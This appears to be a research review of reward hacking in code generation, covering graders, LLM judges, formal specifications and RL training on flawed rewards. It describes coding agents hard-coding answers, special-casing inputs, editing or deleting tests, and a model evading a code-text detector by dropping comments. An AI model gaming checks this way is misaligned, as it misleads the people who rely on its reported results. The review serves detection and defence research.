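Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, argue that a test writer trained on a fixed set of bugs can improve only so far, so they keep changing the bugs. Once their test-writing model can break a program, a second model writes new attempts at the problem until one passes the current test but fails the full human-written suite. That attempt becomes the next program to break. The trained model broke wrong programs with a correct test 36.99% of the time, compared with 16.24% for UTGen, an earlier system trained on fixed examples.

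The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the moving targets, because ATGen also uses a different training method, and a version without moving targets already did much better than earlier systems. The researchers also preferred natural mistakes to bugs planted by a model, because they worried that planted bugs would teach the test writer to look for artificial faults. That makes sense for ordinary errors, but it may give the test writer little practice on deliberate shortcuts.

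#### Judges that must show the failure

A language model can also judge a program directly, and a good way to check its rejections is to require an input that breaks the program. Deng and colleagues trained a model called Arbiter to do this. It gets a problem and one program, with no hidden tests or reference solution, and it can run code. If it rejects the program, it must also supply a generator for a breaking input. A separate judge then checks that the input is legal and that the program fails on it.

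The researchers first tried rewarding the verdict alone. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could score well by answering "wrong" without testing anything. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final scheme, a correct rejection without evidence earns 0.05 points out of 1, and an input that breaks the program adds 0.75.

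Training raised Arbiter's success rate at breaking wrong programs from 40.61% to 62.67%. On a set with both right and wrong programs, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.41% to 87.41%.

A grader that rejected a program only when it had a counterexample would make very few false rejections, provided the validator, reference and checker were sound. But it would accept the 37% of wrong programs for which Arbiter failed to find a counterexample.

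Relying on the model's verdict as well catches more wrong programs, but it also rejects correct ones. On the harder contest problems, one version of Arbiter rejected 23% of the correct programs, and 22% of the programs it accepted were wrong. With an added penalty for accepting wrong programs, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell only to 19%, while the share of correct programs rejected rose to 37%.

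### Reading the code

Every method so far judges a program by its outputs. Reading the code can reveal a stored answer even when that answer happens to pass the tests. On a task with no input, reading the code may be the only way to tell whether a program computes 5050 or just prints a stored value.

The instructions for TestJack, the audit system from Yao and colleagues, include a simple rule, which is to collect the numbers and strings in the submitted code, find those that also occur in the tests, and review each match by hand. A match on 0 or an empty string is usually harmless, but a match on an exact expected output is suspicious. The rule would flag the lookup program for its stored lists, but not `return len(xs)`, which contains no numbers or strings.

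A language model can judge the whole program instead. In *hacktrace*, GPT-5.4 sorts programs into eight categories, which separate hard-coded output and special cases from honest mistakes. This distinction is hard to draw. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that models tended to describe degenerate implementations as poor engineering rather than reward hacking, even after the researchers made the instructions more direct. It is safer for a grader to check whether the program meets the specification, since a wrong program should fail whatever its author intended.

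#### Three detectors on the same submissions

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to catch shortcuts. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and a file of visible tests that the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they held back 30% of the tests, up to ten. They looked for programs that passed only the visible tests, asked language models to judge the code, and checked whether the test files had changed. People reviewed the flagged cases.

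**Held-out tests.** Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Ten were shortcuts or partial solutions: five of Claude Code's seven, four of Codex's five and one of Gemini CLI's two. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Assuming the held-out tests were valid, they were right to reject all fourteen programs, but treating each failure as cheating would have wrongly flagged the four honest attempts.

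Three partial solutions by Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, still passed every visible and held-out test because the problem's tests covered too little. Claude Code took a similar shortcut in another program, which searched every possibility for inputs up to size 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large tests probably had the answer 0.

A check for changed test files flagged Gemini CLI six times, once for editing the test script and five times for deleting it after the tests had passed. The program was correct in the case with the edit, and the deletions did not help any program pass. The check is easy to run and worth having, but it can't catch a wrong program that leaves the test files alone.

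**Language-model judges.** The researchers tried seven models on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. They kept nine problems apart as ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers:

| Judge | Clear problems: false alarms | Clear problems: missed | Ambiguous problems: false alarms | Ambiguous problems: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
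| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges work very well on clear problems and that held-out tests add little. However, only about a dozen submissions contained confirmed reward hacking, and going by the reported rates, about four of those were on clear problems. That count would not include a shortcut that every method missed. Contest programs are also short, and they note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger code bases.

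Tests that reject correct programs can encourage shortcuts, as the ambiguous problems show. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the first sample the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. A program that solves the problem as stated has almost no chance of printing that pair. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems, compared with about one of the 145 clear ones. The ambiguous problems need a checker that accepts any valid answer.

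#### Correct programs that look like shortcuts

Rules against stored answers and special cases run into trouble because good programs contain both:

```python
DAYS = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]

def days_in_month(m):          # months 1 to 12, not a leap year
    return DAYS[m - 1]

def factorial(n):              # n is 0 or more
    if n <= 1:
        return 1
    return n * factorial(n - 1)

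def sort(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 16:
        return insertion_sort(xs)
    return merge_sort(xs)
```

The first function is a table of outputs, and it is correct because it has an entry for every allowed month. The second returns the constant 1 for inputs 0 and 1, which is correct because 1 is the factorial of both. The third chooses between two sorting routines based on the list's length, so it is correct if both routines are.

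Judges can wrongly flag code like this. GPT-5 flagged one correct program as a partial solution because it contained a number described in the comments as tuned for performance. Above a certain threshold, the number affected only the program's speed.

A grader can avoid most of these false rejections by using suspicious code as a hint about what to test next. If a program contains a table, the grader looks for an allowed input that isn't in it. The calendar function passes because its table covers every allowed month, but the lookup program fails on the first test list that its author didn't store. If a program branches on list length, the grader tries lists on both sides of the boundary. Somebody has to decide from the code alone only when there are no other inputs to try, as in the 5050 task.

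### Proof against a formal specification

A proof covers every allowed input at once, so there are no test inputs for a program to store or recognise. In Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, the author writes down what must be true of the result, and a tool called a verifier checks that the code guarantees it. For the largest-number task, the result r must satisfy two conditions:

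**r ≥ x for every number x in the list, and r is one of the numbers in the list.**

No program that returns a constant, looks up stored answers or picks its answer from the list's length can satisfy both conditions on every list. Neither condition is enough alone. A program that always returns one billion, the largest number the task allows, would pass the first condition, and a program that returns whichever number comes first in the list would pass the second condition.

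*SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write specifications, gives a Dafny example with only the first condition, that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. The lists hold non-negative integers with no upper limit, so no constant satisfies the condition for every list. A program that returns the sum of the list does satisfy it, because the sum is never smaller than any one of the numbers.

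Gabor and colleagues describe a well-known case of the same mistake in sorting. GenProg, a system that evolves programs, had to produce a program that sorts a list. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so the evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which has no items out of order. The test should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

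*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether models can write verified programs, reports a problem with one of its own specifications. The task is to combine two lists by convolution, a kind of sliding weighted sum, but the specification fixes only the length of the result. A length-keyed program could return the right number of zeros and still have a valid proof.

#### Measuring how much a specification leaves open

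*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for weak specifications. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that the specification allows for input x. The specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it contains more than one for some input. For example, a specification that only requires the output r to be at least as large as every number in the input list is weak, because A([8, 3]) contains 8 and every larger integer.

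To show that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a second program that also passes the verifier but gives a different output on some input. In one example from their data, the program must count the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but the specification requires only that the count not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with `result := 0`, and the verifier accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original program returns 462, while the replacement returns 0.

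Of 3,910 specifications from two collections, 3,323 were weak. Most of these were already labelled weak, but in one large group, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak too.

A weak specification, which allows more than one output for the same input, isn't always faulty. A seating problem with many valid plans needs a specification that allows them all. A specification that allows exactly one output for each input can still require the wrong one. So the test finds places where a shortcut might fit, but a person still has to compare the specification with what the program is for.

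#### "Verified" with nothing to prove

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on the result. For those programs, the verifier had checked such things as whether the program stops, but not whether its answer is right. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a definition in a separate specification, but a condition can be meaningful without such a reference, so the 94.7% is a better measure of the problem.

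The researchers' own system always ties the proof to a separate specification. Even then, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of Rust tasks failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% on another. Some of those failures may come from faulty tests, but a specification that doesn't match the task would also cause such failures. In the researchers' example, a specification for the largest-number task accepts any non-negative result, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes the verifier.

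Shortcut probes can also test a formal specification. Vempaty and colleagues recommend a check from VeriContest, a benchmark for verified code. The check turns the formal condition into a program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. If the condition accepts 0 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7], it needs to be fixed before anyone uses it in a proof.

A grader that requires a proof also rejects correct programs that lack one. On 687 contest problems in Rust, with ten attempts at each, the researchers' system succeeded from start to finish in 535 of 6,870 attempts, or 7.8%. Some of the other attempts must have been wrong programs, but such a grader can't distinguish those from correct programs with unfinished proofs.

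## How often models write shortcut programs, and what rewarding them does

The harm from a weakness in a grader depends on how often models write wrong programs that pass because of it, such as lookup programs. If the grader's verdicts are used in training, the harm also depends on whether rewarding these programs makes them more common.

### One model under different rules

*hacktrace* measured how the rules affect how often a model writes shortcuts. The small model Qwen3-8B worked on contest problems, could read the visible tests, and had up to three turns to pass them. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, even one that failed.

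| Can the model edit the tests? | Does the prompt invite shortcuts? | Attempts | Attempts with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 25,352 | 21.6% |
| No | No | 4,000 | 0.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 15,200 | 16.3% |
| Yes | No | 3,040 | 19.5% |

With locked tests, how often the model took shortcuts depended almost entirely on the prompt. One version invited them by telling the model that a program could recognise the example inputs and print the stored outputs. Without that invitation, 37 of 4,000 attempts took a shortcut, on ten of the 125 problems, and about half of those 37 passed the visible tests. An earlier trial with a plain prompt found no shortcuts in 160 attempts. This is consistent with a rate of 0.9%, at which a sample of 160 has about a 23% chance of containing none.

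When the model could edit the tests, removing the words "by any means necessary" from the prompt hardly changed how often it took shortcuts. It still took one in 593 of 3,040 attempts (19.5%), and in 570 of those it changed the tests. In the other 23, it hard-coded answers, special-cased inputs or bypassed the check. Those 23 are 0.8% of all attempts, close to the 0.9% rate with locked tests. The 19.5% therefore mostly measures how often this model edits a test file when it can, and is little help in estimating how often a grader with locked tests will receive a shortcut program.

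Shortcut programs can be even rarer when stronger models solve contest problems. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) studied how the cost of AI coding varies between programming languages. Five models each solved 100 contest problems in four languages, for a total of 2,000 sessions. The models could see every test and were told in the prompt that no other tests mattered. The researchers found two programs with a hard-coded answer, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, found one test that contradicted it, and added a special case for that input.

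The true number may be higher than two, because the researchers checked by hand only the programs that a language model had flagged. But the low rate makes sense, because these models had up to 40 turns per problem, while Qwen3-8B had three short ones, and a model that can solve a problem should be less likely to fake the answer.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses tasks whose tests conflict with their specifications, according to *hacktrace*. In the largest-number task, for example, a test might accept only 4 for the list [4, 9, 1]. A correct program returns 9 and fails, so any program that passes must have departed from the specification. This makes measurement simple, because nobody has to judge whether a pass was honest. But the benchmark shows how a model behaves when no correct program can pass, and the same model may behave differently on a task it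 can solve.

### Why the published rates can't be averaged

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for current models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* are 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

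CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives different figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, and the next-lowest model is at 39%. Neither benchmark measures shortcut programs alone. The article's examples of reward hacking include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work. No grader of program outputs could detect either.

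The wording of the prompt can also change how often models reward hack. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an earlier test of OpenAI and Anthropic models on four scenarios, found that the rates were highly sensitive to prompt wording. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the behaviour.

The studies also divide by different totals. *hacktrace* reports shortcuts as a share of all attempts, including those that failed, but someone who relies on a grader wants to know their share of the accepted programs. In the setting with locked tests and no invitation, 28% of the 4,000 attempts passed the visible tests, including about half of the 37 shortcuts. Shortcuts therefore made up a little under 2% of the passes, about twice their share of the attempts. If the problems had been harder, fewer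 honest attempts would have passed, and the same number of working shortcuts would have made up a larger share of the passes.

The figures of 0.1%, 0.9% and 62.8% are more useful for identifying when shortcuts are a greater risk than for calculating an average, which wouldn't describe any model on any task. The risk is greater when the prompt permits shortcuts, when the model can edit the tests, or when it can't pass them honestly. Even when these conditions are present, the shortcut rate for a particular grader has to be measured from the programs submitted to it.

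### Random errors leave a usable signal

All the rates so far describe models as they were when someone tested them, and training on a grader's verdicts can change them.

The direction of the change depends on how often the grader accepts wrong programs (its false acceptance rate, f) and correct ones (its true acceptance rate, c). Suppose the grader's errors are random, so each verdict depends only on chance and whether the program is correct. Then a correct program earns an average reward of c, and a wrong one earns f.

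The usual training procedure, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each program's reward with the average for its group, meaning all the programs the model wrote for that problem. Take a group of two correct and six wrong programs, with c = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The average reward is

**(2 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3) / 8 = 0.45.**

On average, a correct program scores 0.45 above this and a wrong one 0.15 below it. Individual verdicts will often be wrong, but over many groups the correct programs gain.

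Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how the model changes. Let p be the probability that the model writes a wrong program, η the size of the training steps and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and let J = c − f. Then:

**dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².**

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model sometimes writes correct programs and sometimes wrong ones. The sign of J therefore decides the direction:

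- If c is greater than f, wrong programs become rarer.
- If c equals f, there is no systematic change.
- If c is less than f, wrong programs take over.

A grader that accepts 60% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones should still improve the model, though slowly. If it accepts only 40% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones, training makes the model worse. Under the equation, nothing changes if the model never writes a correct program (p = 1), because there is none to reward.

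Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model on Python problems and randomly flipping the grader's verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In theory, as long as J is positive, noise affects only how fast the model learns, so training with a noisy grader eventually produces the same model as training with a perfect one.

Real training runs end before they reach the long-run result. In the same experiments at J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 when there were no errors.

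Their survey also shows that the effect of wrong rewards depends on the model. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. Checking that c > f is a good first step, but it doesn't guarantee that training will work.

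### An error that repeats

A fixed test suite makes the same errors on every run, so running the grader again doesn't help. In the largest-number task, if the tests contain the numbers 1 to n in random order, the grader always accepts `return len(xs)`. Suppose one wrong program in 20 is `return len(xs)`, and the grader rejects all other wrong programs and accepts every correct one. Then f is 5%, c is 100% and J is 0.95, which looks nearly perfect, but `return len(xs)` still gets the same reward as a correct program.

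The arithmetic of GRPO can make this worse. The procedure takes each reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces a program. Here are two groups of eight:

| Programs in the group | Advantage of an accepted program | Advantage of a rejected program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 1 length-keyed, 4 other wrong ones | +1 | −1 |
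| 1 length-keyed, 7 other wrong ones | +2.6 | −0.4 |

In the first group, training reinforces the length-keyed program just as much as the correct ones. In the second, it is the only program that passes, so its advantage is more than twice as large. A shortcut can therefore get its strongest reinforcement on problems the model can't yet solve. If all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

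The shortcut won't necessarily spread. The model must first write it, and correct programs may spread faster. Experiments are needed to find out whether it spreads with real test suites.

### Training on a weak test suite

Rajan's audit counted benchmark tasks that accept a wrong patch, but did not train a model on them. Zhang (2026) ran such a training experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

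The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with an average of 3.1 tests each. MBPP+ provides extra, automatically generated tests for the same tasks, with an average of 105.4 per task. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang then scored both versions on 292 new tasks using extra tests.

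The version trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 90% interval runs from −0.42 to +0.74, so there may be no difference. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75.

That bound is less reassuring because the gains from training were small. Both versions improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 or 1.7 points on new HumanEval+ tasks. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the improvement.

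The weak original tests had a much larger effect on the training score, raising it by 8.37 points. Anyone who judged progress by that score would have seen an improvement that did not carry over to new tasks.

#### What the reward paid for

Some attempts earned a reward by passing the original tests but failed the extra ones. Because the extra tests can also be wrong, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these attempts and confirmed 1,342 (47.57%) as wrong code. Many of the others failed for reasons other than a bug. Some extra tests rejected correct programs, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, or expected a different convention, and some programs hit a resource limit.

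The 47.57% has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the attempts come from the same few tasks. It also depends on the review rules. The share was 68.84% under Zhang's first set and fell as the rules excluded more failures that were not the program's fault. An audit that treated every failed extra test as proof of a bug would have counted about twice as many wrong programs.

#### Old mistakes, not new tricks

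These attempts made up 14.5% of the rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from none. They should have become more common if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests.

Most of the wrong programs rewarded during training were predictable before it began. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests during training. On the 77 tasks where this check had found a weakness, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks.

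The untrained models also made the same mistakes. Zhang looked at 11 cases where a typical wrong output kept earning rewards. In nine of them, the output was at least as common among the untrained models' falsely accepted programs as among the trained models'. The model also didn't settle on one trick, since all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong in the largest case were different. Zhang's explanation is that the weak tests kept rewarding mistakes the model already made, and the model didn't learn new ones from them.

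Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results. The share of confirmed wrong code was 45.37% for deepseek-coder and 62.78% for Llama, though Zhang audited the Llama attempts less thoroughly. Doubling the training to 800 steps did not increase either share, but the Llama test would probably have missed a rise of four points.

These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems. They concern unintentional mistakes, since a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. A larger model might find shortcuts that these models couldn't, and longer tasks might give it more opportunities to do so.

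The average could also hide worse performance on particular tasks. On 47 new tasks where the original tests had a known weakness, the first model did 1.60 points worse when it had trained on the original tests. But deepseek-coder did 1.39 points better, so the effect may be due to chance.

### When one habit fools the grader everywhere

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built errors into the grader and got much worse results. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these exactly, so the researchers could track the models' true accuracy while a faulty grader determined the rewards. With a perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

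| Error built into the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Some verdicts flipped at random | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Correct answers rejected if they use a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Wrong answers accepted if they are close enough | Stops improving too early |
| Any answer accepted if it contains "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
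| Any answer accepted if it contains "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with the word "Certainly" and 0.6% with the word "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader.

The third error resembles the tolerance in a GPU kernel checker. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the models had learned to get close to the correct one. Almost every attempt then received the same reward, so training didn't push the models toward exact answers.

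Rewarding the two words had different effects. A model can open with "Certainly!" and then do the sum as before. But when "python" earned the reward, the models began to write Python-like code and make up its output. In one example, a model answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training rewarded the invented results, and the models lost an ability they had started with.

To explain such differences, the researchers use two quantities, both measured before training. One is how often the model already produces the trigger, meaning the feature that fools the grader. The other they call the conditional advantage:

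**C(t) = the average true advantage of the attempts that contain trigger t.**

"True" means a perfect grader sets the rewards. C(t) is positive if attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative C(t) led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive C(t) usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C(t) died out and did no harm, because the model produced them too rarely for the reward to reinforce them.

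The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one experiment, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the grader accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This grader made strictly fewer errors than the original, yet training went worse, probably because the rewards now pushed the models' answers in one direction.

False rejections did much less damage. One grader rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them.

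When the researchers used a perfect grader on every tenth step, the models that would otherwise have stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step.

#### The same problem with code

Some ways of cheating work on every coding problem, and *hacktrace* reports the effect of rewarding them in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps and rewarded it for passing the visible tests. After training, 82% to 91% of its passes on new problems were cheats, and only 5% to 8% of all its attempts on them were honest passes. The cheating figure counts tampering with tests as well as writing shortcut programs.

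They then subtracted a penalty from the reward, set by a detector that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. With a strong enough penalty, cheating fell to 1–5% of passes. Honest passes that also succeeded on the hidden tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%. So the model could solve more of the problems than it did under the plain reward.

The size of the penalty matters because a shortcut that passes starts with a reward of 1, while an honest failure starts with 0. If the largest possible penalty is 0.5, the shortcut still earns more than the honest failure. With that limit, 81% of passes were cheats, about the same as with no penalty.

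A poor detector can fail later in training. One version of the penalty used a detector that looked only at the words in the code. The model's shortcuts gradually lost most of their comments, and by step 240 the detector was missing 339 of 344 shortcuts. Cheating was back to 46% of the passing attempts in training.

### What would reconcile the results

Zhang's wrong programs and Egashira's trigger words are both errors that repeat, but a bug that passes three weak tests on one MBPP task is usually no use on the next. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use it on all the others. Editing a test file also works across problems, so rewarding it has the same effect.

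Gupta and Joshi similarly find, from 58 studies, that the outcome depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs. The train logic puzzles support this, and nobody had deliberately broken their checker. A list of the eastbound trains passes every puzzle, and Gupta and Joshi report that the training reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250. Zhang's runs were longer than that, so their length alone may not explain why nothing grew.

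Ability may also be part of the explanation. GPT-5-mini wrote more of these lists when it reasoned for longer, and a model of 1.5 billion parameters may not find a shortcut that a larger one would.

There may also be harm that coding scores don't measure. According to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. Zhang suggests that ordinary bugs may not have this effect, because a model that makes a mistake isn't learning to cheat, but the MBPP experiment didn't test this.

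A larger version of Zhang's experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train models of several sizes on the same tasks, again with weak tests for one group and strong tests for the other. In some runs, they would also include a shortcut that works on many tasks, such as returning the length of a list when the test lists always have a length equal to the answer. Before training, they would measure how often each model already writes the shortcut and how those attempts compare with its other attempts.

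If shortcuts spread because they work on many tasks, then in models of every size the shared shortcut should become more common and the task-specific bugs should stay as common as before. If the bugs also become more common in larger models, Zhang's reassuring result applies only to small ones.
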